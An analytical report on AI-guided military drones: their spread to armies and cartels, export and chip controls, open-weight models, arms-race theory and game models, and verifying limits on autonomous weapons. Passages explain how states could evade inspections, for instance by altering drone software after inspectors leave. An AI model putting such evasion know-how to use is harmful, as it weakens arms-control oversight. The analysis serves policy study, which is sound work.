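Mexican cartels show how fast armed groups can adopt drones without AI. Kempkey and colleagues cite 5 cartel drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. At that rate, attacks would have more than doubled again in 2023.

These figures are evidence about the spread of drones flown by people. Kempkey and colleagues find that armed groups have so far gained human skill from war zones rather than knowledge of AI. In 2025 Ukrainian counterintelligence was reportedly investigating whether people linked to Latin American cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. Most of the recorded growth in attacks came before that, so such training cannot explain it.

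Brian Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups, expects such groups to carry out AI-guided attacks within a few years. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026), he argues that freely available models may be good enough for them because they can accept errors that an army would not. Fishman co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers, and he acknowledges having a commercial interest in the subject. His argument about lower standards is still sound, because an armed group that does not care whom it hits can skip the most difficult problem in the field, telling soldiers from civilians.

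Other researchers doubt that armed groups will move so fast. Broekaret and Clarke criticise the common assumption that extremists adopt new technology quickly while governments lag behind. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI mostly to reinforce existing trends, such as attacks by individuals, and also to help the police. Armed groups have usually preferred cheap and reliable weapons to sophisticated ones. A cartel that has good pilots and faces little jamming may still be better off with human pilots.

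### How hard it is to catch up

Serhii Kupriienko, a drone maker quoted by Defense One, warns that other middling armies could copy Ukraine's rise. Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann were more cautious about such predictions in 2016, arguing that the effects of drones depend on context. Armed drones helped governments attack militants who had no air defences and helped autocrats control their own people, but the slow, expensive drones of the time would be easy to shoot down in a war between states.

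The war in Ukraine has made their view of war between states outdated. Air defences still destroy drones in large numbers, but armies can now afford the losses. Their broader point about context has held up better. FPV drones are especially useful along a fairly static front, where pilots can work a few kilometres from the enemy. They would be much less useful to a country trying to invade an island far from its coast.

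Horowitz argued in a 2010 book that new kinds of weapon spread more slowly when they require more money and more organisational change in the armed forces. AI-guided drones are cheap, so by this reasoning the main obstacle should be organisational change. Russia's experience fits that prediction. Its army took more than two years of war to set up Rubicon, and announced a separate branch for uncrewed systems only in December 2024.

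Getting the software to work also took time. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes how both armies struggled with AI drones in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to fibre-optic ones. In one video, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. Those problems are now much smaller, and anyone starting today can buy a module already tested in combat.

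Most governments, and some armed groups, can therefore probably get a drone that holds its course in the last seconds of an attack. Far fewer can use thousands of them a day and change the software whenever the enemy adapts. Newcomers can develop that ability faster by drawing on experience from Ukraine, but they still have to train their own people.

### Export regimes

Two voluntary arrangements set common rules for arms exports. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which has 35 members, is strictest about missiles and drones that can carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometres. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members, keeps a control list of conventional weapons and civilian goods with military uses. Members of both decide for themselves which exports to license.

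The export rules mainly cover finished weapons and specialised parts. The Molniya drone carries a few kilograms for up to 80 kilometres, far below the missile regime's threshold. A country that assembles such a drone at home from civilian electronics imports no weapon that an exporter could refuse to sell. Iran's Shahed flies far enough to fall under the missile regime, but Iran belongs to neither arrangement.

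Membership does little to guarantee that a country will restrict exports, either. Russia belongs to both regimes and can block additions to their control lists, because they work by consensus. India also belongs to both, but its companies could legally sell Russia goods that Western sanctions restrict, because India has not adopted those sanctions. The regimes may still slow the spread of large armed drones, which few countries can build, but they have little control over the small drones that cause most of the deaths in Ukraine.

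### Chip rules

US rules on advanced chips cover a different part of the supply chain, the hardware for training and running the largest models. A drone that recognises vehicles doesn't need such chips, so Gupta and Reddie argue that rules based on computing power don't affect many military uses. They also mention a Chinese-made dataset for training software to spot radars and missile equipment on US and allied destroyers. Training such software depends much more on having suitable images than on large-scale computing.

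The rules have also changed too often to be a stable barrier. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department extended them to the worldwide spread of chips and trained models. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw the framework, and in December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie blame the lack of an agreed definition of what the rules should prevent. They would judge an AI system by its user's intent and by what it can do in regularly updated tests. This would cover small targeting models but would be hard to enforce, because inspectors who can count chips in a shipment cannot stop someone copying a file.

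Chip rules probably have more effect on decision-support systems, which need far more computing power than drones do. Russia concedes in its national AI strategy that its access to advanced computing is limited, and Bondar finds that sanctions have left it further behind the United States and China. Russia can only partly make up for this by adapting models that others have trained.

Sanctions on ordinary electronics cover parts used in drones, but smugglers and middlemen can get around them. The same processor may go into a security camera, a factory robot or a weapon, and a trader in a third country can buy it without saying which. Stricter checks on resellers would raise prices and cause delays, but they are unlikely to stop an army that needs one small board for each drone and can pay several times the normal price.

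### Sellers and open models

A seller has the most control over a product that depends on a continuing service. In January 2026, Russian developers began fitting drones on a large scale with terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* found that this let FPV drones threaten supply routes farther behind the front. SpaceX can disconnect any terminal it identifies as Russian, although a buyer may avoid identification by using a false name or a foreign reseller. It cannot disable a drone like the V2U this way, because the V2U needs no connection. A company that sells a chip also has no practical way to switch it off.

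Companies that run AI models on their own servers can also refuse customers. Refusals seem to have an effect, since many Russian developers have complained about losing access to Western models, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission, and a licence that forbids military use will not deter an army already at war. Russia builds government and military applications on the Western models Llama and Mistral and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek.

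Developers could stop releasing the weights of their most capable models. Over time this might hold back planning and intelligence software, if Chinese and Western companies all did it. It would do nothing about drone guidance, because free image-recognition programs are already good enough and nobody can recall the copies. Fishman instead wants safety tests to include open models and the companies that host them to watch for signs of abuse. Fishman admits this would not stop terrorists who run a model on their own computers, but it could slow down those who rely on a commercial host.

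### Data and training

None of these controls does much to limit the spread of skill and combat data, the hardest ingredients to replace. Governments have more control over these than over chips. Ukraine can decide which allies receive its combat video and could require them not to pass it on. Armies can screen foreign volunteers before teaching them to fly attack drones, and they can watch for recruiters who approach veterans after the war.

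Such measures would also miss some transfers. Software trained on Ukrainian video can be exported without the video, and tens of thousands of experienced pilots will eventually need new jobs. Most will never work for a cartel or a foreign army, but a few good instructors can teach many people. Screening is still worth trying because it costs little and does not restrict civilian technology.

### Stopping drones in the air

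Defences can make an attack less likely to succeed however the attacker got the drone, though they do not limit supply. Jamming is cheap and stops many ordinary drones, which is why armies turned to fibre-optic cables and AI guidance. A cable's weight shortens the drone's range and reduces the amount of explosives it can carry, and AI guidance avoids both problems.

Defenders can shoot down any type of drone, but large numbers can overwhelm the defenses. Defense One reported that Ukraine intercepted about 90% of one Russian barrage of drones and missiles in 2026. At that rate, 100 of every 1,000 drones would still get through. Ukraine intends to create the same problem for Russia. It made about 300 long-range drones a day in August and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

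AI could also help defenders. Interceptor drones have to chase fast targets that dodge, and software can react more quickly than a pilot who depends on a delayed video link. Strict controls on guidance software are therefore less attractive, because they could keep it from a country trying to protect its cities while attackers obtained it anyway.

Fishman recommends that likely targets of terrorism adopt jamming and physical barriers. These defenses are feasible for an airport or a power station but usually not for a town in rural Mexico, where it makes little difference to residents whether a person or a program steers an attacking drone.

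## Whether there is an arms race and when rivals can stop one

If governments cannot keep AI weapons from spreading, any limit depends on restraint by the states that buy them. Many people think it is too late for that. In early 2026, Peter Quaranto wrote for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute that the United States and China were already racing to build AI-powered military equipment. Scholars use the term "arms race" more strictly, for countries that arm because of each other. Such countries could both save money by stopping, but countries that arm for separate reasons, such as a war elsewhere or jobs at home, would have little to offer each other.

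### Scharre's argument that there was no race

The political scientist Michael Wallace set out a widely used definition of an arms race in 1979. The countries must be rivals of roughly comparable strength whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other. Their military spending must grow abnormally fast at the same time, and the growth must come from the rivalry, not from domestic causes. Wallace put normal growth at 4–5% a year after inflation, and growth during a race at more than 10% and sometimes as much as 25%.

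In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) applied this definition to military AI. He accepted that the United States and China arguably met its criteria for rivals, but found that they spent far too little on military AI to meet it in full. Bloomberg Government identified $5 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, about 0.7% of the total. Private companies invested much more, but mostly in products that were not weapons.

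Spending on AI can grow very fast from a small share of the budget, but doubling the $5 billion would have raised total US military spending by only 0.7%. AI therefore could not have caused abnormal growth in Wallace's sense. The weakness in Scharre's argument is the $5 billion figure. Conn (2017), in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, reported that the Pentagon had requested $12–15 billion for AI and autonomous weapons for 2017, more than twice Bloomberg's figure for 2020. Estimates vary this much because there is no agreement on what to count.

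### The American budget for 2027

The Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. That is 44% more than Congress enacted for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), and far above Wallace's threshold. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) allots $102.5 billion of the request, or about 7%, to AI and autonomous systems. This share is ten times the one Scharre cited, although the new category also covers supply depots, shipping containers and defences against drones.

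| Item | 2026 | 2027 request | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Pentagon budget | $1.01 trillion | $1.45 trillion | Nearly a quarter depends on a special bill |
| Drones and defences against them | About $25 billion | Over $74 billion | Includes aircraft that people fly remotely |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $226 million | $54.6 billion | Brings together programmes that used to be separate |
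| AI computing infrastructure | None | $46 billion | Serves many purposes besides weapons |

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) says the autonomous warfare group's budget increase appears to be the largest in one year for any defence programme or office. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request puts all uncrewed programmes under common oversight for the first time, so some of the increase may be existing spending relabelled. The total for drones and counter-drone systems is a fairer measure, and ExecutiveGov reports that it is triple the 2026 level. The computing programme is new, since it had no funding in 2025 or 2026, according to the trade site Defence Blog.

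The Pentagon may never get most of this money. The whole $102.5 billion depends on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that only $1 billion of the autonomous warfare group's request is in the regular budget. *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reported that leading Republican appropriators doubted there would be such a bill. In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion to expand the stock of autonomous weapons from thousands to millions, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026).

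The draft spending bill that Senate appropriators released in November is much smaller, at $1.07 trillion. That is about 6% more than Congress enacted for 2026, before adjusting for inflation, or slightly more if one includes items the bill leaves out, such as military construction. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* highlights $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. That would still give the group at least thirteen times its 2026 budget, but total US military spending would probably grow at a roughly normal rate.

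A race in one kind of weapon can also be invisible in total spending. Freedberg (2026) reports in *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the Pentagon might give up some expensive traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones if it doesn't get the special bill. The United States could then build AI weapons very quickly without abnormal growth in its budget.

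### What China is doing, and why

The evidence on China is much weaker. Its official defence budget grew by 7.2% in each year from 2023 to 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold for a race. According to Newsroom America's *Deputy Secretary of War Feinberg Releases Economic Analysis* (2026), the Pentagon claims that China really spends the equivalent of nearly $1 trillion a year, with annual increases of up to 15%. The Pentagon made this claim while asking Congress for more money, which is a reason to treat the estimate carefully. Neither figure separates AI from other spending.

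In 2025 China publicly demonstrated four-legged "robot wolves" that can fire guns, and a September parade in Beijing included uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones. These displays show that China is developing the same kinds of weapons as the United States, but not how many it is buying.

It is also hard to tell how far each country is responding to the other. The best evidence on the American side is Replicator, a programme for mass-producing cheap drones that the Pentagon launched in 2023 to counter China (Defense One, 2026). The autonomous warfare group absorbed it in late 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also cites the threat from China, along with Russia, Iran and North Korea, to justify more spending.

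States have other motives too. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) promises hundreds of thousands of jobs, a domestic reason of the kind Wallace's definition excludes. The Pentagon also says its drone programme draws on lessons from recent conflicts. Kempkey and colleagues argue that small wars speed up competition between great powers by showing which AI weapons work. Washington and Beijing may therefore both be copying Ukraine, in which case their programmes would look alike even if neither were reacting to the other.

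The competition looks more like an arms race than it did in 2021, and a large special bill in the United States would strengthen the case considerably. But anyone who calls it a race with confidence still has to guess how much China spends on these weapons and why. Russia and Ukraine fit the term better in one respect, because each adapts its drones to the other's within months. But most research on arms races concerns countries that are not yet fighting each other.

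Scharre's other argument, that rivals can make each other less safe without spending much, is more convincing today. If one country lets machines respond faster, its rival may feel forced to do the same. Neither gains an advantage, and both lose some control over their forces. Regulators can make every firm pause when automated trading causes a sudden market crash, but no authority can make rival armies pause.

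### Two games that rivals might be playing

Game theory offers two explanations of why countries might race even though both would be better off showing restraint. Suppose countries A and B each choose between restraint and racing. The tables list A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, the best result for each country is to race while the other holds back.

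| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is better for A whatever B does, because A's payoff is 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B has the same incentives, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

The **stag hunt** is named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could leave to catch a hare. In this game, mutual restraint is the best result for both countries.

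| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now prefers restraint if B also chooses it, but A would be badly exposed if it chose restraint and B raced. If p is the probability that B chooses restraint, A's expected payoff is 4p + (1 − p) from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Restraint is better only if p is more than 1/2.

Two countries, A and B, in a stag hunt may race because each thinks the other is in a prisoner's dilemma. If A believes there is a 60% chance that B will race whatever A does, A should race too. B will then see A's new weapons and conclude that it was right to suspect A. If A trusts B but expects B to distrust it, A should still race.

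Secrecy makes this worse. Conn quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, as wanting "our competitors to wonder what's behind the black curtain". Such uncertainty might deter an attack, but it also gives a rival reason to assume the worst.

Whether rivals face something closer to a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what a country would gain by racing alone. For dangerously unpredictable weapons the gain is small, so a ban on them resembles a stag hunt, and trustworthy information might be enough to sustain it. A ban on drones that can hunt infantry despite jamming is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance alone would not help there, because a country that fully trusted its rival would still want to cheat.

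### How soon cheating must be answered

Restraint can last even in a prisoner's dilemma if two countries face the same choice repeatedly, because a country that cheats now can expect its rival to retaliate later. Suppose both start out showing restraint, and each will race permanently once it finds that the other has cheated. As in the first table, a country gets 4 for cheating alone, 3 for mutual restraint and 2 for mutual racing.

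Let δ, the discount factor, be the present value of one unit received in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and is higher for a more patient government. Let k be the number of rounds in which a government that cheats has an advantage before the other side responds.

1. Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ).
2. Cheating brings 4 in each of the first k rounds and 2 in every round after that. This is worth [4(1 − δ^k) + 2δ^k]/(1 − δ).
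3. Restraint is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4 − 2δ^k.
4. This simplifies to δ^k ≥ 1/2, so δ must be at least the k-th root of 1/2.

| Rounds before a response (k) | Lowest δ at which restraint lasts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

If each round lasts a year and the rival responds after one year, a government must value next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's for an agreement to hold. If the response takes three years, it must value next year's payoff at least 79% as much. Faster detection therefore makes an agreement possible between less patient governments. But detection is only part of the delay, which also includes the time the victim takes to decide on a response and build its own weapons. A country could shorten this delay by keeping a factory ready to produce a banned drone, though its rival might see the factory as preparation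 for cheating.

A larger gain from cheating makes restraint harder to sustain. If the payoff from cheating alone were 6 instead of 4, δ^k would have to be at least 3/4, and the minimum δ at k = 3 would rise from 0.79 to 0.91.

Fear that the competition will soon end has a similar effect. Suppose a government values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's, but thinks there is a 20% chance each year that a breakthrough will end the contest for good. Its effective δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. It would keep an agreement if cheating brought a response within two years, but not if the response took three. Leaders who talk about a decisive lead in AI may therefore make agreements harder to sustain, even if nobody ever gains one.

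The threat to race for ever is also risky because inspectors make mistakes. If there is a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, the agreement has only about a 60% chance of lasting ten years even if nobody cheats. A safer threat is to race for a limited time and then return to restraint. With these payoffs, a cheat gains one unit in each round before the response and loses one in each round of punishment, so the punishment must last longer than the cheating did. After three years of undetected cheating, the other side would have to race for at least four years.

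### Weapons for attack and defence

The political scientist Robert Jervis connected these games to weapons in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that the danger depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether other countries can tell which one a weapon is for.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Others cannot tell what a weapon is for | The most dangerous case, since even peaceful countries must buy weapons that threaten others | Countries still alarm each other, but both can be fairly safe |
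| Others can tell | A peaceful country can show its intentions, but an aggressor may still attack | The safest case |

An arms race slows down if each side can offset the other's new weapons with fewer of its own. If each side needs only half as many weapons as the other has just added, 100 new attack drones lead to 50 new weapons, then 25, and the build-up fades out after about 200 in total. If each side needs 1.5 times as many, the additions grow from 100 to 150 to 225 and have no natural limit.

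AI weapons do not fit neatly into any one of these cases. In Ukraine, short-range drones help the defender by inflicting heavy losses on advancing troops, while long-range drones have made it easier to attack cities. It is also hard to tell whether many drones are meant for attack or defence, because one that patrols a border can attack across it after a software change. Some differences are visible, though. The Pentagon's request includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones, partly to protect more than 250 sites, and $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems. China has more reason to respond to a million one-way attack drones than to interceptors around American power stations. But the interceptors may still worry China somewhat, because a country that is safe from retaliation can attack more freely.

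### Cutting safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition affects safety when several teams try to be first to build an extremely powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety work from 0 to 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

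Suppose there are two teams and both know each other's ability. Their enmity is how much they dislike losing to each other. It runs from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If the leading team is too careful, the other can overtake it by taking more risk. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 60%, and at 0.2 or less the leader can choose complete safety.

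The model suggests that a country with a comfortable lead can be more careful, but that a country only just ahead of a rival it fears is much less able to do so. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that having more teams, or knowing more about everyone's ability, can increase the danger. Openness therefore does not always help. Governments that publish how they test weapons may reassure each other, but a government that learns a rival has almost caught up may cut its own testing.

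Military AI differs from this model. There is usually no single winner, and an unreliable weapon endangers its own side first, so commanders have their own reasons to want good testing. But militaries do skip tests. Scharre describes how schedule pressure led the developers of the V-22 Osprey, a US aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. Ending an arms race would remove one reason for poor testing but leave others in place.

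### Arms races and war

Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers to see whether arms races lead to war. He found that 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that he had counted the same few races and wars repeatedly by splitting the two world wars into separate pairs of countries.

Hostility can cause both arms races and wars, which makes it hard to tell whether racing itself leads to war. Suppose that half of 1,000 pairs of rivals race, and 20% go to war whether or not they race. Among 10,000 less hostile pairs, 5% race and 1% go to war, again whether or not they race. War would then follow in about 10% of the pairs that raced and 2% of those that did not. Racing would look five times as dangerous even though it had no effect. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998)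 therefore urged researchers to test whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious.

In *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl found that arms races happen mostly between established rivals, and that racing is associated with a higher risk of war among rivals but not among countries in general. This suggests that rivalry explains much of the simple correlation between arms races and war, but probably not all of it. Even among rivals, cause and effect are hard to separate, because governments arm faster when they already expect to fight.

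The United States and China are established rivals, so this research suggests they have more reason than most countries to worry about an arms race. Still, neither would necessarily be safer if it stopped arming alone, because a large imbalance can tempt the stronger side to attack. Agreeing to slow down together would avoid that problem, but it would not settle the dispute over Taiwan.

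## Whether limits on military AI can be verified

If the United States and China agreed to slow down together, the agreement would probably not last unless each could discover cheating soon enough to respond. Satellites and inspectors can often detect cheating on missiles and warships that early. Military AI is harder to check because the part that matters is software, which satellites cannot photograph and an army can replace in minutes.

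### One drone, two kinds of control

An armed drone whose operator picks every target can look exactly like one that picks its own. The two may differ only in their control software, as the physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024) notes in *Verification Is Possible*. Inspectors could in principle read that software, but armed forces would find this far too intrusive, and the owner could install another version after the inspectors left. Altmann concludes that it is practically impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack on its own.

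Nuclear inspectors have had something physical to measure. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked alike from outside, but a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use this example to explain what AI verification lacks. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence about a network's behaviour that all experts would accept. Even if they could, the evidence would apply only to the version they had examined.

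### What inspectors learn by accident

Inspections make secret cheating much harder. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments rarely allow them. An inspector looking for banned drones also sees where the base keeps its fuel and how many of its aircraft can fly, which a rival could use in an attack.

In their model, one country may arm in secret while another monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort produces a new weapon in a given round, and τ the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. The cheat gains G from the weapon, pays k to try for it, and loses S, the benefit of the agreement, if the other side finds out. The other side always notices a finished weapon, so the chance of discovery is λ + τ(1 − λ). Leaving out discounting, the country will keep the agreement if

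[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the left side is 1 + 9τ and the right side is 5, so monitoring must have at least a 44% chance of detecting a secret effort. If cheating becomes a little quicker and λ rises to 0.12, the minimum rises to 57%. Software that an army can alter overnight raises this minimum in the same way.

There is also a maximum, because if monitoring exposes too much, the country doing it may prefer to attack or build up its own forces instead of keeping the agreement. Suppose the monitored country can safely allow enough access for a 60% chance of detection. A deal is then possible at any chance of detection between 44% and 60%. If it can safely allow only 30%, no deal is possible, although both countries would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the transparency–security trade-off. They find that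 without it, some level of access would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq, for example, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Those governments had some reason for suspicion, since Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

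Politics can also change the trade-off. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, for example after a change of leader, can lead states that had expected deception to take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

### Technology with civilian uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They classify 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which affects how closely inspectors must look. They also classify them by how widely armed forces and the economy use them, which affects how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see.

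| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and tanks: deals are possible if inspectors have limited access |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Production of nuclear fuel: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: a "dead zone" for arms control |

A technology can move between these groups. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in the 1960s partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in silos that were easy to tell from space-launch centres, and the United States no longer demanded inspections.

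Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to stay in the dead zone, and they call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. That seems too sweeping, because they treat AI as a single technology. They also ask whether a technology is military or civilian, but the main difficulty with autonomous weapons is telling whether a person will decide when to fire. A drone with missiles under its wings is obviously military, but it looks the same either way.

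One practical proposal is to limit what states do with AI instead of what they possess, because rivals can observe actions. For example, a rule could require uncrewed vessels to keep a safe distance apart. But a state learns of a violation only when it happens, possibly after people have died. Some behaviour also remains hidden. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a rival probably could not observe how another country uses AI in controlling its nuclear weapons.

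### Limits on visible hardware

Governments could avoid the software problem by limiting observable features, such as a weapon's size, range or payload. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of swarms of small drones that hunt people. A treaty could ban all small armed drones, autonomous or not. Cold War negotiators similarly limited whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads.

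Inspectors would look for guns, bomb bays and the mounts that hold weapons under a wing. They would learn how many armed drones a base had, and probably something about the rest of the base, but nothing about the drones' software. The method is ready to use, since European states inspected tanks and aircraft this way under a 1990 treaty on conventional forces.

Cheating would be easy with small drones, because soldiers can tape explosives to a civilian model in a few minutes. The greater problem is that many states would have to give up weapons they already have. Altmann counted about 40 countries with armed drones in 2024 and concluded that it was too late for a complete ban. Ukraine, which relies on drones for most of its strikes, would refuse. Such a limit is more realistic for large weapons that few countries have yet built, such as uncrewed armed submarines.

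A narrower rule might require every armed drone to carry a working radio or cable link. Russia's latest V2U drones, which have no such link, would fail an inspection. But adding a modem would be cheap, and the drone's software could operate without using it.

### Random inspections and the update that follows

Inspectors could also test the weapons themselves. Suppose a country has declared 10,000 armed drones and has secretly given 5% of them software that selects targets. If inspectors test 45 drones chosen at random, the chance that none of them has the software is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%, so the inspectors have about a 90% chance of finding at least one altered drone.

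| Share of drones altered | Chance that 45 inspections find at least one | Inspections needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 22 |
| 5% | 90% | 45 |
| 1% | 36% | About 230 |
| None yet | 0% | No number is enough |

The size of the fleet makes almost no difference to these figures, so 45 inspections would work about as well for a million drones as for 10,000. But if 1% of a million drones were altered, that would be 10,000 drones, enough to matter in a war, and 45 inspections would probably miss them all. The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered drone they examine. If they recognise only half, their chance of finding at least one when 5% of the fleet is altered falls from 90% to 68%.

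A country could defeat the inspections by keeping every drone compliant until the inspectors leave, then altering all 10,000 with a software update that night. The inspectors would find nothing however many drones they tested. Random inspections work better for missiles because an illegal missile takes months to build and has to be stored somewhere in the meantime.

Lamberth and Scharre consider two ways to guard against secret changes to a weapon's software. A monitoring device on each weapon could alert inspectors whenever the software changed. But armies often update their software just before fighting, and a rival that received thousands of alerts during a crisis might assume an attack was coming. Engineers could instead put the permitted program on a chip that nobody can rewrite. That would prevent remote updates, but a technician could still install a cheap replacement board.

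Inspectors may do better by looking for preparations, such as testing. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Gubrud and Altmann expected powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing, which a state would struggle to hide. Foreign observers could attend exercises, and satellites could watch test ranges. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann also proposed routine visits to sites where states develop, make and store remotely operated weapons.

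This argument was more convincing in 2013 than it is now. Russia and Ukraine can test autonomous functions in combat, and other countries can buy software that has already been tested that way. An army could also collect most of the test data it needed without breaking any rule, by having an operator approve each target its drones selected during an exercise. Visits and observers might still expose a programme for large swarms, because units would have to practise using them together.

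### Proving that a person gave the order

Nobody can prove in advance what a drone will do, so Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to show after an attack that a person had ordered it, without giving the enemy useful information during the war. Their scheme relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.

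1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The army keeps this recording.
2. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, calculates a hash of the recording and adds the time of the command.
3. The station sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which also logs when the weapon fires. The command must come before the shot, and the presence of the hash on the weapon shows that the two were in contact.
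4. An international organisation collects the hashes, either on inspection visits or through a secure connection.
5. Later, usually within about a year, the organisation asks for the recordings of some attacks. It picks them at random or because something looked suspicious, and recalculates each hash. If the codes match, nobody has changed the recording.

Altmann suggests making a request when a weapon may have reacted faster than a person could, or when a swarm may have split into more independent groups than the available operators could control.

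The hashes would reveal very little, though perhaps more than Gubrud and Altmann allow when they say that a thief would get only gibberish from the database. From the number of hashes and their time stamps, an enemy could learn how often each control station had attacked, which it would want to know during the war.

A matching hash proves that a recording has not changed since the attack, but the recording could have been misleading from the start. For example, an operator might press a button every time the machine proposed a target, without looking at it. Gubrud and Altmann tried to prevent this by requiring that the commander be able to judge the target without relying on machine recognition, but few armies that use AI would accept that. A government could also use unregistered weapons, or claim that enemy shelling had destroyed its recordings. If it made that claim often, the missing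 recordings would themselves be suspicious.

Jamming is a more basic problem, because the scheme depends on a radio link and AI guidance lets a drone operate without one. Altmann proposes that a drone that destroys itself in the attack send its data to the control station beforehand. The data could show that an operator had chosen the target before the signal failed, but not whether the drone then switched to another target.

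Armed forces already record many of their remote attacks, and standard software can calculate the hash codes. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, which is more plausible for a large reconnaissance drone than for a $500 drone that flies once. Nobody has tested the complete system, and he acknowledges that researchers still need to study how states might cheat. Two rivals could start with a voluntary trial on a few large drones, with a trusted third party holding the codes.

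### Investigating after an incident

Investigators can learn something about an attack without glass boxes by examining wreckage, interviewing witnesses and collecting video from the internet. Ukrainian specialists learned much of what they know about the V2U by taking recovered drones apart. Investigators can already do this kind of work, and governments have less reason to object to it because it reveals nothing about weapons they have not used.

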